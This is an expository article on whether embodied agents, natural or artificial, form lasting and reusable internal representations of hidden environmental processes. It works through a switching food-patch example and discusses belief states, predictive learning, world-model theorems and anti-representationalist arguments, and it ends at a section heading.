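# Whether embodied agents can form reusable internal representations of environmental processes

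## The question, and an example of an agent tracking a hidden process

An embodied agent is a system that senses its surroundings and acts on them through a body. Animals and robots are examples, and researchers also build simulated agents that move about a small artificial world, find food and run out of energy. Much of what matters to such an agent is hidden processes, which are parts of the environment that change over time by their own rules and that the agent senses only in part. For example, a food patch may turn from rich to poor while the agent is elsewhere.

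It is an open question whether an agent can form lasting internal states that represent such processes without being told what processes exist. It is also open whether the agent can reuse those states in new situations, roughly as a person applies the word "drought" to one field and then another. An internal state here means the values of the agent's own variables at a given moment, such as the activity of the memory units in a neural network. Engineers have a practical reason to ask. Hemion (2016), in *Discovering Latent States for Model Learning*, observed that the learning agents of the time mostly acquired each skill from scratch, whereas animals draw on knowledge gathered elsewhere. Philosophers have an older reason, since they have no agreed account of how something inside a system comes to be about something outside it.

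In *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, Ma and Narayanan (2026) use "embodied" only for presence in the physical world. They argue that intelligence needs only grounding, a consistent tie between an agent's symbols and something outside them. The wider sense of "embodied", which includes simulated bodies, fits the experiments better because many of them run in simulation.

### Sensing, acting and memory

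An agent and its environment form a loop. At each step the agent receives an observation, its internal state changes, and it acts. The action changes the world or the agent's place in it, which affects the next observation.

An agent needs no memory if each observation contains all the relevant information. Hemion imagines an agent that moves along a line and reads a single sensor. If each position always gives the same reading, position alone predicts the reading perfectly. But if some positions can give two readings, depending on an outside factor that the sensor does not measure, a predictor without memory can do no better than chance at those positions. The only way to improve it is to add an internal state that tracks the outside factor.

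This condition is partial observability, and Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, set out a now-standard way of handling it. In their example, a robot in an office building that chooses each action from its latest observation alone will do the same thing in every corridor that looks the same. They therefore divide the agent into two parts. One part maintains a belief state, the probabilities that an ideal observer would assign to the possible states of the hidden process given what the agent has sensed so far. The other part chooses actions from the belief state alone. This is enough because a correctly computed belief state contains everything in the agent's history that bears on the present state of the world. Computing it requires a correct model of how the world changes and what it causes the agent to sense, which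 in their scheme the designer supplies.

When no model is available, the usual substitute is a recurrent neural network. At each step it computes a new memory from the old memory and the new observation, h(t) = f(h(t−1), x(t)), so whatever it retains of the history must fit in a fixed number of values. Training adjusts f but does not require the memory to resemble a belief state. Even so, *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments* (2022) reported that the memory of agents trained on reward came to contain a large amount of information about the belief state.

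### Training without labels

A label is outside information, given during training, about what the agent is sensing. For example, a programmer might tag certain moments as "rich". Two kinds of training signal don't require labels.

A prediction objective rewards a system for forecasting its own future sensory input. The right answer is the input that arrives one step later, so no one has to supply it. If the system forecasts a smell with probability 0.6, training adjusts the network according to whether the smell occurs. This signal includes neither the label "rich" nor the number of conditions the patch can be in.

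A survival objective rewards or selects an agent for staying alive, or for keeping bodily variables such as energy within bounds. *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability* (Keramati and Gutkin, 2014) defines drive as the distance of these variables from their ideal values, and reward as the drop in drive that an outcome causes. If drive is the square of the energy deficit, one of the forms the theory allows, a meal that cuts the deficit from 6 to 3 earns 36 − 9 = 27. The same meal earns 16 − 1 = 15 if it cuts the deficit from 4 to 1, so food earns more reward when the agent is hungrier. The reward measures how eating changed the body and does not describe where the food came from.

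An agent can seek food even without a reward for food. *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (Mylonas and Moreno-Bote, 2026) places an agent in a five-by-five grid with two food sources whose availability switches out of sight. The agent loses one unit of energy per step and can no longer move when its energy reaches zero. Its only objective is to keep its future actions varied, which is effectively a survival objective because a dead agent has no options. The agent therefore travels to food, moving between the two sources as its energy and its belief about them change. The designers built in the belief update, so the experiment shows what an agent can do with a belief state but not whether it would have acquired one.

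Both objectives depend on the hidden process, and learning is possible only because they carry some information about it, but they can carry too little. Allchin (2026), in *When Does Reward Teach State?*, trained recurrent networks to steer hidden automata (small machines whose state changes with every symbol) towards a target state, with a single reward at the end of each episode. Among automata in which no symbol ever merges two states, no record of the state could be recovered from the network in 86 of 103 fresh cases, although networks of that kind can represent it. On a five-state counter, Allchin added an extra stream of observations and a loss for predicting it. This did not help when the stream was pure noise, but when one symbol in ten identified the state, the network learned the state well. Most of that gain came from the informative observations, and a smaller share came from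 the prediction loss. The automata are easier to track than a food patch in one respect, because their state follows with certainty from the symbols the agent has seen. The network has to compute and remember the state, but it does not have to weigh probabilities.

### The symbol grounding problem

*The Symbol Grounding Problem* (Harnad, 1990) is the best-known statement of the philosophical side of the question. A computer program manipulates tokens according to rules that depend only on the tokens' shapes. People can interpret the tokens as standing for things, but that meaning is in the people, not the program. Harnad compares the program to someone trying to learn Chinese, as a first language, from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese, where every definition leads to more meaningless marks. The problem is how a symbol's meaning could belong to the system itself. Harnad proposed building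 meaning up from the senses. The system learns to detect the features that distinguish horses from everything else, attaches a name to the detector's output, and then combines names into descriptions. An agent that had grounded "horse" and "stripes" in this way could recognise a zebra at first sight from the description "horse with stripes".

In Harnad's sketch, the detectors learn from sensory input paired with labels, which are feedback that supplies the names. An agent with only a prediction or survival objective has to find the categories without these labels. Not everyone would accept that a working detector is enough, either. Van Hateren (2015), in *How the Symbol Grounding of Living Organisms Can Be Realized*, argues that a causal connection between an object and an internal variable does not by itself make the variable about the object.

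### A food patch that switches

In a small example, a food patch is either rich or poor, and at every step it switches with probability 0.1. An agent beside the patch senses a smell with probability 0.8 when the patch is rich and 0.3 when it is poor. The agent starts with no information, so its initial belief that the patch is rich is 0.5. Neuroscientists use similar tasks. *Inverse Rational Control* (Wu, Schrater and Pitkow, 2018) models an animal foraging at two boxes where food appears and disappears at fixed rates, and a colour cue gives an ambiguous sign of whether food is present.

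Now the agent senses one smell. Bayes' rule weighs each condition by how probable it made the smell:

belief in "rich" = (0.8 × 0.5) / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5) = 0.40 / 0.55 = 0.727

The agent then walks out of range and gets no more information about the patch, which keeps switching between rich and poor. The patch is rich one step later if it was rich and stayed rich (probability 0.9) or was poor and switched (probability 0.1).

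| Steps since the smell | Arithmetic | Belief in "rich" | Distance from 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 / 0.55 | 0.727 | 0.227 |
| 1 | 0.9 × 0.727 + 0.1 × 0.273 | 0.682 | 0.182 |
| 2 | 0.9 × 0.682 + 0.1 × 0.318 | 0.645 | 0.145 |
| 3 | 0.9 × 0.645 + 0.1 × 0.355 | 0.616 | 0.116 |
| 10 | 0.5 + 0.227 × 0.8¹⁰ | 0.524 | 0.024 |

At each step, the belief's distance from 0.5 shrinks to 0.8 of what it was. If b is the current belief, the next one is 0.9b + 0.1(1 − b) = 0.1 + 0.8b, and its distance from 0.5 is 0.8 × (b − 0.5). For a patch that switches either way with probability H, the factor is 1 − 2H. Here H is 0.1, so the distance after the smell halves in a little over three steps.

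When the agent is beside the patch, unlike when it is out of range, smelling nothing is evidence about the patch, because a poor patch produces no smell with probability 0.7 and a rich one with probability only 0.2. One step after the first smell, the agent's belief that the patch is rich is 0.682. Smelling nothing at that step would lower it to 0.380, and a second smell would raise it to 0.851.

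A good memory for this patch should fade with time. When a single smell came ten steps ago and nothing has come since, the patch is rich about 52 per cent of the time, so an estimate still set at 0.727 would be badly overconfident. A memory that faded faster than by a factor of 0.8 per step would discard information that was still good. The ideal rate of forgetting therefore depends on how often the patch switches. Glaze, Kable and Gold (2015), in *Normative evidence accumulation in unpredictable environments*, derived the same dependence for any hidden source that switches between two conditions with probability H per step. If H = 0, the observer should forget nothing, and if H = 0.5, the past is useless. They also found that people judging which of two sources produced a dot on a screen adjust their forgetting to the rate of change, though imperfectly. In 65 of the 111 sessions, however,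 participants saw the correct answers for a stretch at the beginning and end of each block, which weakens the result as evidence about learning without labels.

The same relation holds in artificial memories. In *Why Linear Recurrent Memory Works in Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning*, Zhao, Eberhard and colleagues (2026) built simple linear memories that track a hidden state, and found that the memory should decay more slowly when the environment is less random. A single memory unit that multiplies its previous value by 0.8 would fade at exactly the right rate while the agent is out of range, but it would not update correctly when a smell arrives, because Bayes' rule is not linear.

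If the agent returns to the patch after one step, a belief of 0.682 implies a smell with probability 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.682 = 0.641. An agent that had forgotten the first smell would forecast 0.55. Training on a prediction objective favors remembering the patch at this point only because of this small improvement in the forecast.

### Properties that can come apart

To say that an agent "represents" the patch could mean several different things, and the example separates them.

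An internal state is persistent if it keeps information about a process after the senses stop supplying it. An agent that eats whenever it smells food may do well beside the patch without any persistence. The fading belief in the table has as much persistence as is possible for this patch.

A symbol-like state is distinct from its alternatives, lasts, and can be combined with other states and reused in different situations. The belief of 0.727 is not distinct, because it fades gradually to 0.682 and then 0.645. Suppose the agent instead had a switch with two distinct positions, "rich" and "poor", that changed only when the belief crossed 0.5. While the agent is out of range, the belief approaches 0.5 but never crosses it, so after thirty steps the switch is still at "rich" although the odds are almost even. The switch is more like a symbol, but it doesn't capture the growing uncertainty about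 the patch. An agent could keep both a category and a degree of confidence, but it would need some reason to develop the category.

Hayes (2026), in *Predictive Allostatic Organization in Recurrent and Spiking Agents Under Partial Observability*, reports agents with some of these properties but not others. The agents foraged in a seven-by-seven grid under an energy limit. Their internal activity early in an episode predicted later success with a score of up to 0.802, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Disturbing their internal mechanisms changed their behaviour or what their activity predicted. However, Hayes found that the internal states did not divide cleanly into categories, and declines to call them symbolic.

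Reuse means that the agent uses the same internal state, in the same format, in situations or tasks other than those in which it learned it. Suppose the agent learned about the patch by smell and now meets one that it can judge only by colour. The agent has reused the state if colour drives the same memory and the old foraging behaviour follows. If it has to form a second memory for coloured patches, it hasn't reused the state, even if each memory tracks its own patch well.

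A network's memory might track the patch closely without affecting the part of the network that chooses actions. Allchin found networks whose activity encoded the hidden state but which still controlled the automaton poorly. A probe, a small model trained afterwards to read a state out of a network, cannot show whether the network uses that state. For that, an experimenter has to intervene and change the encoded state directly. Even when an agent does use a belief, its behaviour also depends on its objective. In Mylonas and Moreno-Bote's grid, agents with the same belief update but a different objective mostly stayed near one food source.

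Reference is the hardest of the properties to pin down. An internal state has reference when it is about one particular thing, so that it can be right or wrong about that thing. A memory that rises with the smell might be about the patch, the smell, or the meal to come, and we can't tell which as long as the three go together. Cases of error help. Of first smells sensed at a belief of 0.5, 27 per cent come from a poor patch. If such a smell sets the switch to "rich", the switch is wrong about the patch but right about the smell. Misrepresentation occurs when an internal state indicates one thing while the world is otherwise, so this case counts as misrepresentation only if the switch is about the patch.

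How an internal state changes with repeated rewards can also help distinguish the candidates. *Inference-Based Decisions in a Hidden State Foraging Task* describes a task in which only one of two sites can give rewards at any moment. A single reward proves that the site is active, so ten rewards are no stronger evidence than one. An internal state that keeps rising with each reward is following the payoff, while one that reaches its maximum after the first reward behaves like a belief about whether the site is active.

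Errors are harder to locate when beliefs are graded, because a belief of 0.727 is correct after a single smell even if the patch is poor. A graded belief is wrong when it rests on false assumptions about the process, and Wu and colleagues gave their simulated forager such assumptions. Food appeared in one box with probability 0.15 per step and disappeared with probability 0.05, so the ideal belief about a closed box faded by the same factor as in the food patch, 1 − 0.15 − 0.05 = 0.8. The forager assumed probabilities of 0.2 and 0.1, so its belief faded by a factor of 0.7. Wu and colleagues recovered these mistaken assumptions from the forager's actions and observations alone, but only by supposing that it acted rationally on them.

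There are four competing views on how much of this an embodied agent can acquire unaided. The first is that learning to predict is enough to produce internal states that stand for hidden processes. The second is that an agent can survive without such states. The third is that symbol-like states need either a discrete bottleneck (a channel that passes only a few distinct signals) or other agents to talk to. The fourth is that a state refers to something only if it has a function for the agent. The views differ on whether an observer can read the process from the agent's memory when the agent has no sensory input, whether the same state can be used in new situations, whether changing the state changes what the agent does, and whether the state stands for the process, its cues or its reward.

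## The view that learning to predict produces such representations

The first view is that an agent trained only to forecast its own sensory input will learn to represent the hidden processes behind that input, because no other way of forecasting works as well. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) traces the idea to the psychologist Kenneth Craik, who in 1943 described intelligence as running an internal model of reality ahead of events. Its supporters now have two mathematical arguments, one about what an accurate predictor has to remember and the other about what an outsider can recover from the choices of an agent that achieves many goals.

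### What an accurate predictor has to remember

An agent beside the food patch can't accurately predict its next sensation from the present one alone. Suppose it starts from a belief of 0.5, senses the patch twice, and smells nothing the second time. The probability of a smell at the third step is 0.502 if it smelled something the first time and 0.390 if it didn't. A predictor that retains no information about the first step can't get both probabilities right.

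A predictor doesn't need to keep the whole history, however. It can use one summary for two histories that give the same probabilities to everything that could happen next, without losing accuracy. If the patch never switched, a smell followed by nothing would leave the same belief, 0.432, as nothing followed by a smell, so an accurate predictor could treat the two histories as one. When the patch switches with probability 0.1, recent evidence counts for more. The first history then gives 0.380 and the second 0.506, and the predictor has to keep them apart. The rules of the hidden process therefore determine which histories a predictor can merge, so supporters of the view expect its memory to take on the structure of the process.

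Computational mechanics, a theory that derives the structure of a process from the observations it produces, makes the idea exact. Two histories h and h′ belong to the same causal state if, for every possible future,

Pr(future | h) = Pr(future | h′)

Shalizi and Crutchfield (1999), in *Computational Mechanics*, proved that the causal states form the smallest representation consistent with accurate prediction. *What Is a Macrostate?* (2003) explains that any other grouping of histories that predicts equally well only divides the causal states more finely. So if an agent's memory supports perfect forecasts, the causal state can be computed from that memory. Causal states are defined only in terms of observations, so nobody has to tell the agent what processes exist.

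A causal state is linked to the hidden cause through the belief state and, despite its name, is not the cause itself. In the food patch, the belief determines every forecast and different beliefs give different forecasts, so each causal state corresponds to exactly one belief. *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (2026) applies this reasoning to learned models. When an agent senses only part of its surroundings, its memory has to approximate a belief about the hidden state, which makes memory "a theoretical necessity".

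The correspondence has limits. A minimal predictor would ignore a vitamin in the food if it made no difference to anything the agent could sense. And if the patch stayed the same while a changing wind made the smell come and go with the same probabilities as before, the causal states would be the same. Accurate prediction therefore requires a state that tracks something with the right statistics, but that state need not represent the patch.

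The smallest accurate summary is also not very symbol-like. The patch has only two conditions, but different histories can produce infinitely many different beliefs, so exact prediction requires infinitely many causal states. Li (2026), in *On the Dynamics of Observation and Semantics*, argues that physical limits force an agent's internal states to become discrete and combinable, because erasing a bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy and an agent with a finite power supply can therefore process only so much. The limit is very loose, though. At room temperature, one watt can erase about 3.5 × 10²⁰ bits per second, so the energy requirement alone would not make a forager replace a graded belief with a two-way switch.

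A more practical difficulty is that the proof assumes perfect prediction, which training doesn't achieve. At the food patch, remembering a smell improves the forecast by only about 0.025 bits one step later and about 0.0004 bits ten steps later, on the usual logarithmic score. A network could therefore forget the smell within ten steps and still predict almost perfectly.

### Models of the environment, the agent and the two together

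In *Agentic Information Theory*, Crutchfield and Jurgens (2025) define a cognitive agent as a system that builds a minimal optimal predictor of its environment. Their agent only observes. An embodied agent's actions also affect what it senses, so it has more than one thing to predict.

In *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems*, Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues (2026) distinguish three kinds of model and define causal states for each. A model of the environment predicts the observations that would follow any sequence of actions. A model of the agent predicts the actions that would follow any sequence of observations. A joint model predicts only the actions and observations that the agent and environment actually produce together.

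The three can differ greatly in size. In one of their examples, the environment has a hidden state that is either 0 or 1. One action resets it by a fair coin toss, and the other holds it fixed. After each action the agent gets a noisy reading of the state. Suppose the reading is correct with probability 0.8. After a reset and one reading of 1, the belief that the state is 1 is 0.8. If the agent holds and reads 1 again, the belief rises to 0.941, and a third such reading raises it to 0.985. The agent can hold indefinitely, so a full model of the environment needs infinitely many states.

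Baltieri and colleagues then connect this environment to a simple controller that resets, holds once or twice, and resets again. Long runs of holding never happen, so most of the possible beliefs never arise, and the joint model needs only five states. They also prove that, in general, a model of the environment covering only the actions the agent might take needs at most one more state than the joint model, to mark actions outside that range. In this example, that means at most six states.

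An agent trained on its own experience may therefore form a compact and accurate internal state that describes its routine rather than its environment. The five-state model predicts everything that happens while the controller runs, but it contains no forecast for a third hold. Similarly, an agent that always sniffs once at the food patch, leaves for thirty steps and comes back will find a smell with probability 0.55, to within 0.0003, whatever it smelled last time. It can predict the smell almost as well as possible without remembering anything about the patch, which an agent that comes back after one step can't do.

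Whether an agent that learns to predict forms a memory of a hidden process therefore depends partly on how it usually acts. An agent that acts in varied ways has more reason to acquire a model it could use elsewhere. These results concern ideal minimal models, and Baltieri and colleagues leave the analysis of trained networks to future work.

### Recovering a model from an agent's choices

The second argument is based on agents' competence. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved that, under certain conditions, an agent cannot achieve a wide range of goals without having learned how its environment works. They present the result as an answer to Rodney Brooks's proposal that intelligent behaviour needs no internal model.

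The environment has a finite number of states, all visible to the agent. Its rules don't change, and every state can be reached from every other. P is the probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. The simplest goals are to bring about some condition now, at the next step or eventually. A sequential goal is a series of these simple goals, and its depth is the number of them in the series. A composite goal is met by achieving any one of several sequential goals.

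A bounded goal-conditioned agent receives a goal and chooses actions based on that goal and the history so far. A failure rate δ and a maximum goal depth n define its competence. For every composite goal of depth n or less, its probability of success must be at least (1 − δ) times that of the best possible agent. With δ = 0.1, it must succeed at least 90 per cent as often as the best possible agent. The definition does not restrict the agent's internal workings or training.

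Theorem 1 states that the choices of such an agent determine an estimate of every transition probability P, with an error no greater than

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

| Transition probability P | Failure rate δ | Goal depth n | Largest possible error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 10 | 0.149 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 100 | 0.045 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 100 | 0.060 |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 100 | 0.015 |

Depth affects the error more than reliability does. Going from depth 10 to depth 100 cuts the error to less than a third, and at depth 100 an agent that may fail five times as often still gives a fairly accurate estimate. In the last row, the error of 0.015 is larger than the event's probability of 0.01, so a competent agent need not have learned about rare events.

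The proof uses either-or goals. Suppose that pressing a lever releases food with probability 0.9. An experimenter gives the agent a goal that it can achieve in two ways. It can press a red button and then get food on at most k of ten lever presses, or it can press a blue button and then get food on more than k. The agent has to choose a button before it touches the lever, so the button shows which outcome it is pursuing.

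With k = 8, the red option can succeed with probability 0.264 and the blue option with probability 0.736. With k = 9, the probabilities are 0.651 and 0.349. An agent with a failure rate of 0.1 has to choose the better option in both cases, because the worse one would give it only 36 per cent of the best success rate in the first and 54 per cent in the second. As the experimenter raises k, the agent switches from blue to red at k = 9, which gives an estimate of 9/10. The switch generally comes near the median number of successes, and a higher failure rate makes its position less certain.

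Theorem 2 covers agents that pursue only immediate outcomes. To get food at the next step, such an agent only has to know which action is most likely to produce it. Given two levers, it would choose the same one whether they worked with probabilities 0.9 and 0.6 or 0.2 and 0.1. Richens and colleagues prove that the choices of even a perfect agent of this kind place no limits on the transition probabilities. The result does not apply to a system that forecasts one step ahead, because a forecaster has to produce the probability itself.

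Richens and colleagues also tested the method on a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They gave agents between 500 and 10,000 steps of random experience and then tried to reconstruct the environment from the agents' choices. For the most experienced agents, the average error was 0.066 with goals of depth 10 and 0.032 with goals of depth 100. The method worked even though every agent failed completely on some goals, which breaks the theorem's condition. But each agent learned an explicit model from its experience and planned with it, so the experiment shows that the method can recover an existing model, not that agents trained without a built-in model acquire one.

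### From a recoverable model to an internal state

The theorem shows that the agent's policy, the rule that turns goals and histories into actions, contains information about the environment. Richens and colleagues point out that the theorem does not show whether the agent uses this information to plan. They also argue that a network's policy depends on its internal activity, so the model must be encoded somewhere in that activity.

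Even if it is, the model is different from the state an agent needs at the food patch. P describes how the environment changes in general, for example that a patch switches one time in ten. A network can store such a fact permanently in its connections. Knowing whether the patch is rich now requires a persistent internal state that changes with the evidence. The theorem's environment is fully observed, so the agent can look instead of keeping such a state. A giant table listing the right action for every goal and history would satisfy the theorem, and an experimenter could recover P from it, although it contains no separate state that represents anything.

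*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) notes that the term "world model" now covers everything from video generators to policies that contain a model only implicitly. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* sets a stricter standard, which includes a belief over possible states and a way of updating it. Theorem 1 establishes a world model only in the looser sense.

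The theorem also requires an agent that can take on many different goals, whereas a forager trained on a survival objective has only one. Richens and colleagues suggest that the risk of death could favour animals that succeed at varied tasks on the first attempt, but this does not follow from the theorem. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) examines how much an optimal policy for a single goal reveals about the environment, but makes no claim about the form of an internal model. Simple counting shows that the amount can be small. A policy that fixes one of five actions in each of 20 states carries at most about 46 bits, while the environment that Richens and colleagues used had up to 400 independent probabilities.

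Another objection is that agents may be unable to achieve the required competence. In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) consider agents that always choose the same action for a given state and goal, regardless of history. They prove that if such an agent is suboptimal, then for any failure rate below 1, it exceeds that rate on some sufficiently deep goal. It therefore can't meet the condition of Theorem 1 at every depth, so making n very large no longer guarantees an accurate model.

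Lu and colleagues replace the single guarantee with separate ones for individual transitions. The error limit for a transition is tighter if the agent does well on goals that depend on that transition alone. With P = 0.9 and δ = 0.1, the limit is about 0.068 at depth 10 and 0.017 at depth 100. For other transitions, the agent's behaviour does not determine the probabilities. An agent might therefore have an accurate model of one food patch and none of another. Their procedure for certifying a transition also takes the true probability as an input, so it can check what an agent has learned about a known environment but can't discover the rules of an unknown one. Like Richens and colleagues, they assume that the agent sees everything in its environment.

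### Extensions to hidden states

Two papers from 2026 extend the argument to agents with partial information and reach quite different results. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, proves that the transition probabilities can still be recovered when the agent can't see the true state and chooses some actions at random, provided its failure rate is below one half. This holds even if every state looks the same to the agent.

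The explanation is that the goals refer to the true hidden states. A goal might require the environment to pass from one hidden state to another at most k times in n attempts. An agent can achieve this without finding out that it has. In the proof, the best strategy is to choose the first action according to which outcome is more likely, then move at random and ignore all observations. The agent's choices reveal the probabilities, but it has no reason to track the current state of the environment. Cifuentes notes that the result fails if the goals refer to observations instead. To train an agent on the original goals, someone would have to check the hidden state and tell the agent whether it had succeeded. This feedback is a label, so the theorem does not cover an agent that learns unaided.

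In *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Nayebi (2026) proves that, for certain families of tasks, an agent that performs well on average must have a memory that distinguishes histories with different futures. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra had shown that a belief state is enough for acting optimally, but not that an agent must have one. Nayebi's tasks are bets in which the agent uses what it has sensed so far to say whether a certain observation will follow a certain series of actions. Unlike the goals that Cifuentes uses, these bets refer only to things the agent can sense.

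In the food patch, an agent sniffs once, leaves for one step, returns, and bets on whether it will smell anything. If it smelled something the first time, the probability of a smell is 0.641, so it should bet on a smell. If it smelled nothing, the probability is 0.439, so it should bet against. An agent whose memory is the same in both cases has to bet the same way in both. Its best policy is always to bet on a smell, which is the right bet if the first sniff found something. If the first sniff found nothing, it wins 43.9 per cent of the time instead of a possible 56.1 per cent, or 22 per cent fewer wins. The first sniff finds nothing 45 per cent of the time, so the average shortfall is about 10 per cent. Any agent that does better than this must have an internal state that depends on what it smelled.

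This is the strongest support for the first view, because it concerns hidden processes, requires only good average performance and leads to a conclusion about memory. However, it does not settle what form the memory takes. Nayebi shows that, under further assumptions, any two agents that perform almost perfectly must draw the same distinctions, but they may encode them differently. Nothing guarantees that one agent will use the same code for two different patches, which reuse would require.

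The conclusion also depends on which bets the agent faces. Nayebi points out that no theorem can show that an agent must distinguish between states if the difference never matters to its goals. If the forager stays away for five steps or more, the probability of a smell on its return is above one half whether or not it smelled anything before. The best bet is the same either way, so the agent gains nothing by remembering what it smelled.

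## The view that survival can be managed without them

Supporters of the second view think an agent can manage much of life without memories of hidden processes, as the forager can when it stays away for a long time. They think an agent stays alive through good coupling, in which its body and senses respond to the world in ways that keep the combined system of agent and world within safe limits. They see an internal state that stands in for part of the world as one way to do this, but often an unnecessary one.

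### Robots and steam engines

In *Intelligence without representation* (1991), Rodney Brooks drew on robots his group had built to argue for using the world as its own model. One robot's control system consisted of layers, each linking sensing to action on its own. The lowest layer moved the robot away from anything its sonar detected nearby. Another sent it wandering, and a third made it head for distant places while the lowest kept it clear of obstacles. The layers shared no central map, so there was no stored description to go out of date. If someone moved a chair, the next sonar reading reflected the change.

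The philosopher Tim van Gelder suggested in *What might cognition be, if not computation?* (1995) that cognition may work more like a Watt governor than like a computer. The governor keeps a steam engine at a steady speed. The engine turns a spindle with two weighted, hinged arms. When the engine speeds up, the arms swing outwards, and a linkage from them narrows the steam valve, which slows the engine. A computerised governor would measure the speed, compare it with a target, calculate a correction and then move the valve. Watt's device has no such sequence, because the arms and the engine affect each other continuously.

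William Bechtel, another philosopher, replied in 1998 that the angle of the arms represents the engine's speed. The physics partly supports him. When the spindle turns steadily at Ω radians per second, arms of length l settle at an angle θ from the vertical, where

cos θ = g / (lΩ²)

and g is the acceleration due to gravity. Half-metre arms therefore hang at about 38 degrees when Ω is 5 and at 57 degrees when Ω is 6, so anyone who knows the angle can work out the speed. While the speed is changing, though, the arms lag behind it and the formula fails. The governor also has almost no persistence. If the spindle came loose, the arms would soon drop to the same position whatever the earlier speed had been.

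*Predictions in the eye of the beholder* (2020) describes the same governor in terms of active inference, a theory in which a system acts to bring its sensations into line with its predictions. Van Gelder chose the governor for its lack of representations, but it can also be described in terms of prediction. The choice of description does not change the machine, so settling the dispute requires a case where an investigator can look inside the agent and check for particular internal states.

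### An agent that sorts shapes by moving

*The Dynamics of Active Categorical Perception in an Evolved Model Agent* (Beer, 2003) describes a simulated agent that moves left and right while objects fall towards it. It has to catch circles and avoid diamonds. It senses them with seven rays that fan out over 30 degrees, each giving a stronger signal the closer the object is. The rays feed seven sensory neurons, which connect to five interneurons and then to two motor neurons. An evolutionary search adjusted the connections and the speed of the neurons, favouring agents that ended up close to circles and far from diamonds.

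The best agent scored 97.08 per cent on 10,000 trials with random starting positions. The task seems to require a stored category, since the agent has to treat all circles one way and all diamonds another. Beer traced how the agent does this.

At first the agent moves to centre any object in its view. Its neurons take time to respond to new input, so it overshoots. The object is now off-centre on the other side, so the agent turns back and overshoots again, sweeping repeatedly across the object as it falls. When Beer made the interneurons respond faster, the agent was much worse at sorting the shapes.

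The object attracts the agent from some positions in the agent's view and repels it from others. When the object is in a central zone, the agent tends to stop moving. There the object touches at least the five middle rays, and the sensory neurons inhibit the interneurons more than they excite them.

A circle keeps turning the agent back towards the centre. On the last sweep, the agent enters the central zone when its neurons have too little activity left to carry it out again, so it stops under the circle and catches it. A diamond is about 42 units wide and a circle is 30, so a diamond touches more rays from farther away and pushes the agent away over a wider range of positions. Where a circle would turn the agent back for the second time, a diamond makes it pause and then move off.

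No neuron has to signal "circle" or "diamond" for this to work. Beer also swapped one shape for the other during the fall to test whether the agent settles on an answer early and then acts on it. An agent that had stored an answer would ignore a late swap. This agent was mostly committed to catching a circle during its first sweep, but a swap during later sweeps could change the outcome again. Its choice became stable only when the movement was nearly complete.

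The agent's mistakes are even better evidence. Beer used the mechanism to predict that the agent would wrongly catch certain diamonds much wider than any it had encountered, because they would again drift into the central zone. It caught them at widths from about 48 to 55 and, increasingly often, above 59. A stored rule to avoid anything wider than a circle would not produce these errors.

Beer found no detector for circles or corners and no combination of interneurons that stood for width, although the agent's behaviour depended mainly on width. The interneurons' internal states do matter, since the same sensory input can lead to different movements depending on recent activity. But Beer thinks that calling every such state a representation would make the word meaningless, because all physical systems have internal states.

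The agent did not acquire a separate state for each shape, even though its training score depended on which shape it faced. However, Beer analysed only one network in this detail and left open whether others solve the task in the same way. He studied the responses of neurons, the effects of cutting connections and selected views of the network's activity, so a probe trained on all the neurons together might still be able to read the object's width. The task is also easy in one important respect because the object never leaves the agent's view.

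### Tasks about absent things

Clark and Toribio's *Doing without representing?* (1994) had already made this objection to the robots and the governor. These systems can do without internal stand-ins because the world constantly supplies a signal that can guide them. Clark and Toribio called other problems "representation-hungry". Some concern absent things, which give the agent no signal to act on. Others concern properties whose signals vary so much that they share no physical feature. Facchin's *Defusing the representation-hungry challenge* gives the example of the Pope's belongings, which include a ring and a robe that look nothing alike.

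Clark and Toribio described macaques that avoid fights with animals they have seen grooming a high-ranking female, because she is likely to support those animals. They keep avoiding these fights long after the grooming has ended. The scene at the time of a fight may contain no sign of who groomed whom, so the natural explanation is that the macaque has kept a record. Clark and Toribio argued that nobody had yet explained such behaviour without representations, though they did not claim that it was impossible to do so. They also argued that success with simpler tasks did not justify a general conclusion.

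They borrowed their definition of representation from the philosopher John Haugeland. He held that a system represents something if it coordinates its behaviour with a thing that is not reliably present, does so by having something else stand in for that thing, and the stand-in is part of a general scheme. A fading belief about the food patch would meet the first two conditions. The third is closer to reuse, and a memory that works for only one patch would not show that the agent meets it.

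Facchin answers that the objection wrongly assumes that the information an agent needs is usually missing from its surroundings. This answer is partly right about the forager, which can often sniff again instead of remembering. The forager could also store information in its position. If it walked east after smelling food and west after smelling nothing, its location would later show which had happened, with no memory in the network. But an agent that takes the same route in both cases has no such record, so it can use the earlier sniff only if something inside it has kept the result.

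Nakajima (2014), in *Dynamics Underneath Symbols*, evolved agents for a task of this kind. Each agent goes up the stem of a T-shaped maze, meets a token that means "left" or "right", and should take the matching arm. The agent senses only its own cell and the eight around it, and the token can be up to 30 cells below the junction, so the agent often can no longer sense the token when it has to turn.

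After 100 generations, the best agent took the correct arm for only about a third of the token's positions. Its network went through a cycle of activity, and a token's effect depended on when in the cycle the agent met it. By generation 1,500, the best agent took the correct arm wherever the token was and responded to each token in much the same way every time. When both tokens were present, it almost always followed the one it met first. Nakajima thinks that meaning in such agents is generally a process spread over time, but allows that one might credit the later agent with a static representation.

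Longer selection on a task with a delay therefore produced something more like a symbol. The improvement doesn't prove that the network alone stores the instruction, since the agent uses the right-hand wall to turn left and the maze may help store it. The scoring also fixed what each token meant, so the experiment doesn't show that an agent would form such a state unaided. It does suggest that Beer's agent lacked stored categories as much because of its task as because of how embodied agents work in general.

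### Whether every good regulator has a model

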